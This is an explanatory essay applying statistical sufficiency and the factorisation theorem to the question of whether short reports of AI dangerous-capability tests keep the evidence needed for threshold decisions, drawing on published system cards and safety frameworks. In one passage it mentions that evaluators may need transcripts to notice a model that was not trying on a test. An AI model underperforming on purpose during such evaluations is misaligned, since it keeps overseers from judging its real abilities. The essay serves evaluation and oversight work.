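# Sufficient statistics and AI capability thresholds: can a short report of dangerous-capability tests preserve the evidence?

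## Dangerous-capability reports and the threshold question

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help to cause severe harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Developers run these tests before they release a model, usually with many attempts at many tasks, and log each attempt. The people who decide about the release work largely from a summary that contains averages, comparisons with preset marks, and a judgement on whether the model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Statisticians call a summary *sufficient* when it keeps all the evidence in the data about an unknown quantity. Developers and regulators can use the theory of sufficiency to determine when a short report of test results keeps everything relevant to the decision.

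The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' methods in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The report covers three common approaches, all of which produce scores that somebody has to interpret. A developer can compare a new model with an older one it has already judged safe. It can test for a particular skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as the laboratory work that stops most novices from making a weapon. Or it can simulate a large part of an attack, with and without the model's help, and measure the difference.

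### From transcript to determination

The Virology Capabilities Test is a multiple-choice exam that includes images. Anthropic gave it to its model Claude Mythos 5.1 and published the result in the model's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that a developer publishes with a release. Each attempt at a question leaves a transcript containing the instructions, the model's reasoning and messages, any tool use, the final answer and the grading. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Eval Logs*, the institute's testing software, Inspect, records individual samples in one log field and aggregate results in another. Each sample includes its input, output, target answer and score.

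The first step, grading, turns a transcript that may run to many pages into a score, in the simplest case a 1 or a 0. The score leaves out the model's reasoning and the cause of any failure. A model can get a 0 because it lacked the knowledge, slipped at the last step or refused to answer, or because the grader made a mistake. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Viewer* guide suggests filtering the records by score to find out whether "incorrect" marks come from faulty scoring or real failures, a check that nobody can make from the marks alone. Anthropic found that refusals lowered its model's scores on several biological tests, and took some of the scores from an earlier version without the usual safeguards.

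Mythos 5.1 had a mean score of 0.58 on the virology test across all trials. The mean does not show which questions the model got right, or whether repeated attempts at one question agreed. A model that always gets the same 58% of questions right and the rest wrong has the same average as a model with a 58% chance on every question. A count can hide as much as an average. On another test, of whether a model can design DNA fragments that pass the screening of gene-synthesis companies, Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for 1 of 10 target pathogens. The count would be the same whether the model succeeded on that pathogen once in many attempts or every time. Anthropic noted under the chart that the model succeeded exactly once.

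The developer then compares the averages with benchmarks it set beforehand. Anthropic considers a score notable if it is at least 0.221 (the experts' average) on the virology test, or above 0.80 on either of two longer virology tasks. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the virology test's benchmark by about 0.36 and scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the longer tasks. A reader who learns only that it "exceeded the benchmark" each time cannot tell that one margin was about 0.36 and another was 0.01. The reader also does not learn how many attempts each average is based on, which they need to judge how far to trust it.

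At the last step, someone weighs all the evidence, including expert opinion, and writes a sentence for each threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold", the higher of its two levels for chemical and biological weapons. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave that model the same classification based on modestly different results. OpenAI's determinations have the same form. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding that one of its two new models "does not reach the High threshold" for AI self-improvement. Each such sentence has only two possible values, and very many different test records lead to each.

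Different readers receive different versions of the test evidence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group receives a Capabilities Report with the test results and any observations that affect their interpretation. The public may get a redacted or summarised account. Here "report" means everything that a given decision-maker receives about the tests. It is always a function of the transcripts (the same transcripts yield the same report), and one reader's version may be sufficient while another's is not.

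### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer or regulator has said will trigger safeguards or restrictions. By April 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all published safety frameworks, of which thresholds are a core part. Two pairs of thresholds recur below. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines the first pair, two weapons thresholds that the company's system cards label CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines the second pair.

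- CB-1: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, non-novel chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage.
- CB-2: the model can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of this kind.
- High: the model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm.
- Critical: the model could open new pathways to severe harm that have no precedent.

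OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI still used both levels for the models it released that November.

All four definitions describe what people could do in the world with the model's help, and none contains a test score. OpenAI sets numerical marks separately. It calls them "indicative thresholds", which are levels of performance, fixed in advance, that indicate a model *may* have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI says the determination itself "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. So neither company has a fixed formula for turning scores into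 a verdict. This makes it more important for the report to preserve the evidence, because the people making the judgement have little else to go on.

### The decision as a hypothesis test

The frameworks do not specify how an AI model's level of ability relates to the probabilities of its test results, and a statistical treatment of the threshold question needs that link. A *statistical model* supplies it by assigning a probability to every possible outcome of the tests. These probabilities depend on one or more unknown numbers, called *parameters*. In the simplest case, the attempts are independent and the only parameter is p, the chance that the AI model passes any given attempt.

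A hypothesis is a claim about the parameter. A *simple* hypothesis, such as "p = 0.3", fixes the probability of every outcome. A *composite* hypothesis, such as "p is at least 0.5", covers a range of values. The threshold question compares two composite hypotheses, because a model can fall short of a threshold or exceed it by any amount.

A *false alarm* is a finding that the model has reached the threshold when it has not, and a *miss* is a finding that it has not when it has. The two errors have very different consequences. After a false alarm, the developer delays a release or blocks legitimate users, and at the Critical level OpenAI's 2025 framework would require the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A miss can leave a dangerous ability without adequate safeguards, and OpenAI calls harm "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of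 people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

Developers balance the two errors by choosing which statement to act on. When OpenAI first had worrying results from its model Astra, it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) later stated that the model meets the threshold. A developer that tightens safeguards at "cannot rule out" accepts more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

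The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives to the data actually observed. The *likelihood ratio* divides the likelihood of one hypothesis by that of another, and it measures how strongly the data favour the first over the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model above the threshold would pass 60% of attempts at some task and a model below it 30%. Every pass is then twice as probable above the threshold as below it (0.6/0.3), and every failure 4/7 as probable (0.4/0.7). If the model passes 6 attempts out of 10, the likelihood ratio is

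2⁶ × (4/7)⁴ ≈ 6.8

in favour of the higher ability.

What a reader should then believe depends also on what the reader believed before. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis given the data equals its prior probability times its likelihood, divided by the overall probability of the data. If one writes this down for both hypotheses and divides one line by the other, the overall probability of the data cancels, which leaves

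posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by that of the other. A sceptical reader who gave the model a 10% chance of being above the threshold starts with odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these by 6.8 gives odds of about 0.76, or a probability of 43%. A reader who started at 50% ends at 87%. They still disagree, but both multiplied their starting odds by the same 6.8 from the tests.

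After computing the posterior odds, each reader weighs the two possible errors. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards reduce the expected loss whenever the odds exceed 1/10, and both readers should want them. If the two errors are equally bad, the odds must exceed 1, and only the second reader should want safeguards. Each reader has to supply the prior and the relative losses, because a transcript contains neither, and needs only the likelihood ratio from the data.

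Suppose the developer set a benchmark of 7 passes out of 10 and reports only that the model did not meet it. A model above the threshold would miss this benchmark with probability 0.618, and a model below the threshold would miss it with probability 0.989. The likelihood ratio of the shortened report is therefore 0.618/0.989, or about 0.62, so the report is evidence for the *lower* ability.

| Prior probability of being above the threshold | After the ten marks | After "did not meet the benchmark" |
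|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 6% |
| 50% | 87% | 38% |

The sentence is true, and its readers have drawn the correct inference from it. But the posterior odds have fallen to 0.07, so the sceptic who regards a miss as ten times worse than a false alarm would now do without safeguards, though they would have wanted them after seeing the full list of marks. A report of "6 passes out of 10" would have avoided this, because it keeps the likelihood ratio at 6.8. Six passes and four failures can occur in 210 orders, and this factor multiplies the probability of the count under both hypotheses, so it cancels in the ratio.

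The arithmetic also suits the common arrangement in which one organization tests a model and others decide how to act on the results. METR (2026), an independent evaluator that tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, said its task was to collect evidence on the model's ability to speed up AI research, not to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. If such an evaluator's report keeps the likelihood ratio, a developer, an insurer and a regulator can all use it, and the evaluator does not need to know their prior beliefs or how each of them weighs the two errors.

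Composite hypotheses complicate this a little. "At least 0.5" has no single likelihood, so a reader has to take a weighted average of the likelihoods for the values of p in that range, and two readers may choose different weights. Both can use the same report if it preserves the likelihood ratio for *every pair* of parameter values. Dividing the averages for the two hypotheses by the likelihood at some fixed value of p leaves their ratio unchanged, and it turns each likelihood in them into a ratio that the report has preserved. The report therefore preserves the ratio of the two averages, whatever the weights.

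### What the theory can answer

The question can now be put exactly. Write X for the complete set of transcripts, T(X) for the report computed from them, and θ for the parameter, which may stand for a single pass rate or for something more elaborate. For which statistical models does

probability of X under θ₁ / probability of X under θ₂ = probability of T(X) under θ₁ / probability of T(X) under θ₂

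hold for every pair of parameter values and every set of transcripts that could occur? Where it does, the report is a sufficient statistic, and a reader who has it gains nothing about θ from the transcripts. A report that reproduces every transcript passes trivially, so the interest is in the short ones.

The answer depends on the statistical model as much as on the report. In the example, "6 out of 10" was enough because every attempt had the same chance of success and the calculation used only the marks from the transcripts. Using only the marks assumes that, once they are known, the rest of the transcript is equally probable at every level of ability. If strong models fail in a recognisably different way from weak ones, say by solving most of the task before a late error, the text of a failed attempt is also evidence of ability. The count is then no longer sufficient for the transcripts,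 although it may still be sufficient for the marks.

Sufficiency is also separate from validity, which the Frontier Model Forum takes to mean that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure and that its results are a dependable guide to the possible risks. The parameter θ describes performance on the tests. How closely it relates to CB-1 or Critical depends on the tests themselves, and no theorem about summaries can settle that. Anthropic doubts the validity of the DNA test described above. Its automatic grading may reject some approaches that would work and pass some designs that would not yield a functioning virus, and the company intends to retire the test. A report that included every transcript from this test would certainly be sufficient, but readers could still learn little from it about who could build a weapon.

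The gap can also arise because tests may understate the model's abilities. OpenAI regards any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later achieve with better tools and methods. A likelihood ratio from such tests compares hypotheses about what the model did under the evaluators' conditions. Transcripts are worth keeping because they may help a careful reader notice that a task was badly designed or that the model was not trying. Such problems are reasons to doubt the statistical model, and sufficiency guarantees that a summary preserves the evidence only under that model's assumptions.

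## The factorisation theorem: when a summary keeps every likelihood ratio

Checking directly that a report preserves the evidence would require comparing likelihood ratios for every pair of parameter values and every possible set of transcripts. With the factorisation theorem, we only need to check one formula. The report keeps every likelihood ratio if and only if the probability of the data splits into two factors of the right kind.

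### Fisher's definition

The statistician Ronald Fisher, who named the concept, wrote in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922) that "the object of statistical methods is the reduction of data". He meant replacing a mass of figures too large to take in with a few quantities that ideally contain all the relevant information. A statistic meets Fisher's "criterion of sufficiency" when no other statistic from the same sample adds any information about the parameter. Mathematically, the distribution of any other statistic, given the value of the sufficient statistic, does not depend on the parameter.

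Modern textbooks apply this to the full data, which cover every other statistic at once. In the version that Dudley (2013) gives in *Sufficiency*, T is sufficient if the conditional distribution of the data X, given that T(X) = t, does not involve θ. For discrete data this means that

P_θ(X = x | T = t)

has the same value for every θ that gives t a positive probability.

Hodges, in the encyclopedia article *Sufficiency*, illustrates the definition with four tosses of a coin that lands heads with unknown probability p. Of the 16 possible sequences, six contain exactly two heads. Each of the six has probability p²(1 − p)², so given two heads, each has conditional probability 1/6, whatever the value of p. Learning which of the six occurred is therefore like learning the result of a fair die roll, and gives no further information about p.

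Hodges also gives an argument from the mathematicians Paul Halmos and L. J. Savage. The statistician could roll a die to pick one of the six sequences and treat it as the data. It would probably be the wrong sequence, but it would have the same distribution as the real one for every value of p, so any method of inference would perform exactly as well on it. Similarly, a reader who receives only a count of passes could place that many passes at random among the failures and analyse the invented list. *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003), a chapter of MIT lecture notes, proves a general version under mild technical conditions. For any way of making decisions from the full data, some method that uses only the sufficient statistic, possibly with some randomisation, has the same expected loss at every parameter value. The result holds for any losses, so it covers readers who weigh misses and false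 alarms differently.

### The theorem and its proof

Fisher saw that the definition gives little help in finding a sufficient statistic, because applying it requires a candidate and its joint distribution with infinitely many other statistics. He hoped that the method of maximum likelihood, which estimates the parameter by the value that makes the data most probable, would automatically produce a sufficient statistic. Hand (2015) recounts in *From evidence to understanding* that Fisher called such estimates "always sufficient" in the abstract of a talk in November 1921. By the time the paper appeared the following April, Fisher said only that he believed this and admitted he had no rigorous proof. Maximum likelihood estimates are not always sufficient, as the online notebook *Sufficient Statistics* points out, but the factorisation criterion reliably tests whether a statistic is sufficient.

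Write f(x; θ) for the probability of the data x when the parameter is θ. The statistic T is sufficient if and only if there are non-negative functions g and h such that

f(x; θ) = g(T(x); θ) × h(x)

for every x and every θ. The factor g may involve the parameter, but it depends on the data only through the report. The factor h may depend on every detail of the data, but not on the parameter.

For discrete data the proof takes a few lines. We can assume, as La Rocca (2018) does in *Il criterio di fattorizzazione*, that every x has positive probability under at least one θ. This loses no generality, because data that no parameter value allows will never occur.

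*If T is sufficient, the factors exist.* The data x determine the value t = T(x), so observing x is the same event as observing both x and t. The multiplication rule for probabilities gives

f(x; θ) = P_θ(T = t) × P_θ(X = x | T = t).

P_θ(T = t) can serve as g because it depends on the data only through t. The conditional probability can serve as h because, by the definition of sufficiency, it is the same for every θ at which it is defined. If some θ gives t zero probability, then f and g are both zero at that θ, so the equation still holds.

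*If the factors exist, T is sufficient.* Add up the probabilities of all the data sets y for which T(y) = t. They share the same g, so

P_θ(T = t) = g(t; θ) × H(t),

where H(t) is the sum of h(y) over those data sets. Dividing the probability of x by this total gives

P_θ(X = x | T = t) = g(t; θ) h(x) / [g(t; θ) H(t)] = h(x) / H(t).

The parameter has cancelled, which is what the definition requires.

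The result about likelihood ratios follows at once. For any two parameter values that give the data a positive probability,

f(x; θ₁) / f(x; θ₂) = g(t; θ₁) / g(t; θ₂) = P_θ₁(T = t) / P_θ₂(T = t).

The first step cancels h(x), and the second multiplies the top and bottom by H(t). The ratio on the left comes from the complete data and the ratio on the right from the report alone, so a reader of the report can compute exactly the ratio that a reader of the data would. Dudley shows that h also cancels from Bayes' rule. If π(θ) is the prior density, the posterior density is

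π(θ) f(x; θ) / ∫ π(φ) f(x; φ) dφ,

and h(x) multiplies both the numerator and the integral. The report therefore gives each reader the whole posterior distribution that the full data would have given. Fisher rejected this use of prior probabilities and introduced likelihood partly to avoid it, but a sufficient report serves readers on both sides of that dispute.

The theorem also shows whether the text of a transcript belongs in g or h. The probability of a graded transcript is the probability of its mark times the probability of the rest of the transcript given that mark. This second factor belongs in h if it is the same at every level of ability, and in g otherwise.

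### Fifty attempts at one task

Suppose that evaluators give a model 50 independent attempts at a task. The numbers are again invented: a model below the threshold succeeds in 5% of attempts, and a model above it in 20%. The data are a list of 50 marks, and there are 2⁵⁰ possible lists, or about 1.1 quadrillion. The probability of any list with k successes is

f(x; p) = p^k (1 − p)^(50 − k).

This expression depends on the list only through k, so it can serve as g, with h(x) = 1. The count k is therefore sufficient for p, and it has only 51 possible values.

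The likelihood ratio in favour of the higher rate is

(0.20/0.05)^k × (0.80/0.95)^(50 − k).

With six successes, the likelihood ratio is 4⁶ × (0.842)⁴⁴, or about 2.1. With five, it is about 0.45, which favours the lower rate. Each extra success replaces a factor of 0.842 with a factor of 4, which multiplies the ratio by about 4.75.

| Successes in 50 | Likelihood ratio for "above" | Posterior from a 10% prior | Posterior from a 50% prior |
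|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.094 | 1% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 5% | 31% |
| 6 | 2.1 | 19% | 68% |
| 7 | 10 | 53% | 91% |
| 8 | 48 | 84% | 98% |

The result of a single attempt can change the decision. The sceptic in the earlier example starts at 10% and wants safeguards once the odds exceed 0.1. The odds are about 0.05 after five successes and about 0.24 after six.

As with the ten attempts earlier, the order of the successes does not affect the likelihood ratio. Six successes can fall among 50 attempts in 15,890,700 ways, and this number cancels from the ratio.

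The count alone is also enough to set the best possible pass mark. Fisher (1934), in *Two New Properties of Mathematical Likelihood*, used sufficiency to explain a result of the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who had looked for the test with the fewest misses at a given false-alarm rate. Such a test has to sort possible data sets by their likelihood ratio, because otherwise one could improve it by swapping some data sets it classifies as "above" for others it does not. Here the likelihood ratio rises with the count, so the rule becomes a minimum number of successes. If the minimum is six, the false-alarm rate is 3.8% and the miss rate is 4.8%. No rule that uses the full ordered list of marks can have fewer misses without more false alarms.

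### Why "12%" is not enough

Six successes in 50 attempts is a success rate of 12%. This is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of p, which Fisher worked out for this problem as the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. A reader can't turn the percentage back into a count without knowing that there were 50 attempts, and the strength of the evidence depends heavily on that number.

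| Result, each equal to 12% | Likelihood ratio for "above" |
|---|---|
| 3 of 25 | 1.5 |
| 6 of 50 | 2.1 |
| 12 of 100 | 4.5 |
| 60 of 500 | about 1,900 |

Any success rate above about 11.0% favours the higher hypothesis, so a reader told only "12%" knows which hypothesis the evidence favours, but not how strongly. Three successes in 25 should barely change anyone's mind, while 60 in 500 should convince almost everyone. The factorisation criterion also shows that the percentage alone is not sufficient when the number of attempts could vary. If the percentage were sufficient, two data sets with the same percentage would have the same g, so the ratio of their probabilities would be the same for every p. But the probability of a particular list with six successes in 50, divided by that of a list with three in 25, is proportional to p³(1 − p)²², which changes with p.

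Rounding can cause a similar loss even when the report gives the number of attempts. With 50 attempts, the possible percentages are two points apart, so a percentage rounded to a whole number still identifies the count. With 1,000 attempts, "11%" could mean from 106 to 114 successes. At 106 the data favour the lower rate by about 800 to 1, and at 114 they favour the higher rate by about 320 to 1.

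Evaluators do not need to fix the number of attempts in advance, provided they report all of them. Suppose they stop at the sixth success or when the budget runs out, whichever comes first. The probability of a list with k successes in n attempts is p^k(1 − p)^(n − k), times a factor that depends only on whether this stopping rule would have stopped at that point. This factor belongs in h as long as the rule uses only the marks so far and matters unrelated to p, so the pair "k successes, n attempts" is sufficient under any such rule.

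### From pairs of hypotheses to a whole family

In 1922 Fisher split the joint distribution of two statistics into factors and called this "merely a mathematical expression of the condition of sufficiency". According to *Sufficiency and Estimation*, Neyman published the first form of the factorisation theorem in an Italian actuarial journal in 1935. Halmos and Savage proved a much more general version in 1949, and Raghu Raj Bahadur removed a remaining restriction on h in 1954.

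The general version of the theorem also covers continuous data, where the argument above fails because it divides one probability by another and every exact reading has probability zero. Statisticians use densities instead, and a density is defined relative to a reference measure, such as length on a line. A family of distributions is *dominated* if one reference measure works for all of them, meaning that any set of outcomes with measure zero has probability zero under every member of the family. The measure must also be *σ-finite*, which means that the space of outcomes can be divided into countably many pieces of finite measure. Then f(x; θ) can stand for a density, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Factorization theorem* states the criterion in this form.

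Test logs always meet this condition. A transcript is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet, so the set of possible transcripts is countable, and counting measure can serve as the reference measure for any statistical model of them.

Halmos and Savage also showed that, for a dominated family, a statistic that is sufficient for every *pair* of parameter values is sufficient for the whole family. Sufficiency is therefore equivalent to preserving every likelihood ratio in such a family. A sufficient statistic preserves the ratios by the factorisation criterion, and a statistic that preserves them is sufficient for each pair and so for the whole family.

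The fifty attempts show how the proof works. Suppose one knows only that, for every pair of success rates, the likelihood ratio depends on the count alone. Choose one rate as a reference, say 0.05, and write

f(x; p) = [f(x; p) / f(x; 0.05)] × f(x; 0.05).

The ratio in square brackets depends on the data only through the count, so it can be g. The last factor does not involve p, so it can be h. The method needs a reference distribution that gives some probability to everything the other distributions allow, but a family may not contain one. *Sufficiency and Estimation* constructs one by averaging a suitable sequence of distributions from the family with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Domination guarantees that such a sequence exists.

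Without domination the result can fail. In the counterexample in *Sufficiency and Estimation*, the observation is a number between 0 and 1, and the family contains every distribution that puts all its probability on a countable list of points. The possible lists together cover the whole interval, which is uncountable, so no reference measure of the required kind exists. One reduction of the data preserves the likelihood ratio of any two distributions in the family but is not sufficient for the family, and it does not always determine whether the number was below one half.

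A developer who wants to use the pairwise result has to check every pair of values, and one pair of benchmark models is not enough. Suppose that each attempt can end in failure, partial success or full success, with these invented probabilities:

| Ability | Failure | Partial success | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| High | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

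Partial and full success are each twice as probable at middle ability as at low ability, so a report that merges them into "some success" keeps the likelihood ratio between those two levels. But at high ability, a partial success is twice as probable as at low ability and a full success four times as probable, while "some success" is three times as probable. The merged report is therefore sufficient for deciding between low and middle ability, but not for deciding whether the model has high ability.

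### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the true distribution belongs to a stated family. In the example, this means that every attempt has the same chance of success and no attempt affects another. Fisher called the choice of family the problem of specification and left it to the practical statistician, whose choice could be tested with further data. The count of successes does not help with such a test. If all six successes came in the last six attempts, a reader of the full list would suspect that something had changed during the testing, but a reader who saw only "6 of 50" would have no reason to. Hodges warns that a sufficient statistic discards the very details needed to check the model.

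The theorem also requires *a summary rule fixed in advance*. A reader of "6 of 50" uses the probabilities of getting that report from a single set of 50 attempts, which are wrong if the evaluators chose what to report after seeing the results. Suppose they ran two sets of 50 and reported the one with fewer successes. The correct likelihood ratio for a report of six would then be about 79, but the reader would calculate 2.1.

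Finally, a reader who uses the success rates of 5% and 20% assumes that the grading is accurate. Suppose the grader wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts and makes no other mistakes. A model below the threshold would then pass 6.9% of attempts and a model above it 21.6%. At these rates, six passes in 50 have a likelihood ratio of about 0.49 and favour the lower ability. The count is still sufficient for the marks, and a reader who knows the error rate can interpret it correctly. A reader who doesn't know about the errors would wrongly conclude that the count favours the higher ability, and would need the transcripts to discover them.

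### Sufficiency belongs to a summary and a model together

Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the statistical model, as Dudley's examples show for a single list of measurements. If the measurements come from a normal distribution with a known spread, their sum is sufficient for the mean. If the spread is also unknown, a reader needs both the sum and the sum of the squares. If the measurements are instead distributed uniformly between zero and an unknown maximum, a reader needs only the largest one.

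Even a small-looking change of model can make a good summary useless. Fisher considered what is now called the Cauchy distribution, a symmetrical bell-shaped curve that looks rather like the normal curve but has much more probability far from the centre. The average of 100 observations from this distribution has the same distribution as a single observation, so it locates the centre no better than one observation does. The median of a large sample, however, locates it quite well.

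Whether a count of successes is sufficient for the fifty attempts also depends on the statistical model. Suppose the evaluators gave the AI model better tools after 25 attempts, and this doubled its chance of success. An AI model below the threshold would then succeed in 5% of the early attempts and 10% of the later ones, and one above it in 20% and 40%. A failure with the better tools is stronger evidence of low ability than a failure without them, so it matters when the failures occurred. If all six successes came in the first half, the data favour the lower ability by about 160 to 1. If they all came in the second half, the figure is about 40 to 1. The count is "6 of 50" in both cases, but under this statistical model a sufficient report has to give the number of successes in each half. *Minimal* sufficiency concerns how much further a report can shrink before it loses evidence.

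## Minimal sufficiency: the shortest report that can decide a threshold

A sufficient report can still be much longer than it needs to be. For fifty independent attempts with a single success rate, three different reports are all sufficient: the full list of pass/fail results (about 1.1 quadrillion possibilities), the number of successes in each half of the testing (676 possibilities), and the total number of successes (51 possibilities). A *minimal sufficient* statistic is a sufficient statistic that can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, so it can't be shortened further without losing evidence.

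### When two records can share a summary

Anyone who has the list or the pair can work out the total. But the definition covers every sufficient statistic, including ones that nobody has thought of, so it is hard to check directly. The statisticians Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé gave a criterion that uses only the likelihoods. Two data sets x and y may share a summary exactly when

f(x; θ) = c × f(y; θ) for every θ,

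where c may depend on x and y but not on θ. The two likelihood functions are then proportional, and every likelihood ratio is the same for x as for y.

For discrete data the proof is short. Suppose that T gives two data sets the same value exactly when their likelihoods are proportional.

*T is sufficient.* For each value t, pick one data set x_t with T(x_t) = t. Any data set x with the same value has likelihood c(x) × f(x_t; θ). The second factor depends on x only through t, so we can take it as g in the factorisation criterion and c(x) as h.

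*T is minimal.* Let S be any other sufficient statistic, and suppose S(x) = S(y). The two likelihoods then have the same factor g, so f(x; θ) = [h(x)/h(y)] × f(y; θ). They are proportional, so T(x) = T(y). Data sets that agree on S therefore agree on T, so one can compute T from S.

In the fifty attempts, dividing the probability of a list with k successes by that of a list with m successes gives

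[p/(1 − p)]^(k − m).

This is the same for every p only if k = m. The total is therefore minimal, and a report that groups totals into bands, such as "fewer than seven", always loses some evidence. If the number of attempts can vary, the minimal report is two whole numbers, the number of successes and the number of attempts.

By contrast, in the earlier example where better tools doubled the success rate halfway through, the likelihood contains powers of p, 1 − p and 1 − 2p. These cancel in the ratio of the likelihoods of two sets of results only if the success counts match in each half, so the pair of counts is minimal sufficient.

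### One number for two hypotheses

The report can be even shorter if its readers only want to compare two simple hypotheses. If θ can take only two values, two likelihood functions are proportional exactly when they have the same likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is therefore minimal sufficient, so the report can give that one number without losing any evidence about which hypothesis is true.

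This holds however complicated the data are. If three independent tests give likelihood ratios of 2.1, 0.5 and 4 in favour of the higher ability, an evaluator can multiply them and report 4.2. The tests need not have the same format or number of attempts. But the evaluator must know how probable each result is under both hypotheses, and establishing those probabilities is much harder than multiplying the ratios.

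The drawback is that this number answers only the question it was made for. Suppose an evaluator compares success rates of 20% and 5%, publishes the likelihood ratio and omits the counts. Later, the developer decides that 10% is harmless too, and wants to compare 20% with 10%. These two results look the same in the old report:

| Result | Likelihood ratio, 20% against 5% | Likelihood ratio, 20% against 10% |
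|---|---|---|
| 6 of 50 | 2.13 | 0.36 |
| 21 of 186 | 2.13 | 0.0076 |

On the new question, the first result favours the lower rate by about 3 to 1 and the second by about 130 to 1. A reader who has only "2.13" cannot tell which applies. A second ratio would fix this case, and in general a report needs one ratio fewer than the number of hypotheses. A reader who wants to consider every possible success rate needs the whole likelihood function, up to a constant factor. For attempts with a single success rate, the two counts are a very short way to write down that function.

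### When the developer changes the threshold

Developers do change the question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has separate sections on updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research and development. In both cases, the company did more than move a cut-off along a fixed scale.

Anthropic's system cards label the novel-weapons threshold CB-2. In February 2026, Anthropic applied it to AI that could "significantly help threat actors" to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May, it has applied to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, letting a well-resourced team design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The damage now need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Because the new version requires more help but less harm, a model could cross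 either version without crossing the other. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report found that the company's models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

The research threshold changed twice. The February version covered a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. This could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant the pace. The two differ because doubling the inputs to research need not double its output. Since July, the threshold is met if either models can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the company observes or expects a doubled pace of AI progress that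 is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools only made up for a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall pace constant.

If a new threshold is another cut-off for the same success rate, an old report needs to contain only the numbers of successes and attempts. If the threshold concerns a different ability, the report has to separate the results that bear on that ability from the rest. Suppose a model made 25 attempts at tasks where it assists an expert and 25 at tasks that normally require a world-leading specialist, and succeeded 20 times in all. It has shown some sign of being able to replace the specialist if 10 of those successes were at the specialist's tasks, but none if all 20 were at assisting. The total of 20 out of 50 is sufficient only if both kinds of task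 have the same success rate, an assumption that rules out the difference the new threshold is about.

Some revisions need information that no score contains. A report without the cost of each attempt cannot show whether a model could replace researchers at a competitive price. Keeping the transcripts would let evaluators regrade old attempts by new criteria, such as who supplied the crucial step in a design. But if none of the old tests involved the specialist's work, the evaluators have to run new ones.

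A fuller report also lets outsiders see how much of a verdict depends on the revised threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the new weapons threshold reasonable as a primary scenario but worries that it covers only one route to a weapon. Mowshowitz expects developers to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that the bar for such changes should be much higher, especially when a decision is pending. Readers can assess this concern only if they can apply the old and new thresholds to the same evidence.

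Access to more evidence can also lead to a different judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

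### Testing for "at least θ*"

A capability threshold usually takes the form "ability of at least θ*", which is a composite hypothesis. For many statistical models, the best test of this hypothesis does not depend on how far above θ* the AI model is.

A family of distributions has a *monotone likelihood ratio* in T if, for any two abilities θ₁ < θ₂, the ratio f(x; θ₂)/f(x; θ₁) never falls as T(x) rises. A larger T then always favours the higher ability at least as strongly. For k successes in n attempts, with p₁ < p₂, the ratio is

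[p₂(1 − p₁) / p₁(1 − p₂)]^k × [(1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁)]^n.

The first bracket is greater than 1, so the ratio rises with k whichever two rates one compares.

This lets us apply a theorem of the statisticians Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin. Among all tests that keep the false-alarm rate within a chosen maximum at every ability below θ*, the test that declares the threshold crossed when T is large has the fewest misses at *every* ability above θ*. Statisticians call such a test *uniformly most powerful*.

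Neyman and Pearson showed that the best test of θ* against a particular higher ability sorts the data by their likelihood ratio, which here means sorting them by T and choosing a cut-off. The cut-off depends only on the false-alarm rate at θ*, so it is the same for every higher ability. The chance of a large T never falls as ability rises, so a test that meets the false-alarm limit at θ* also meets it at all lower abilities.

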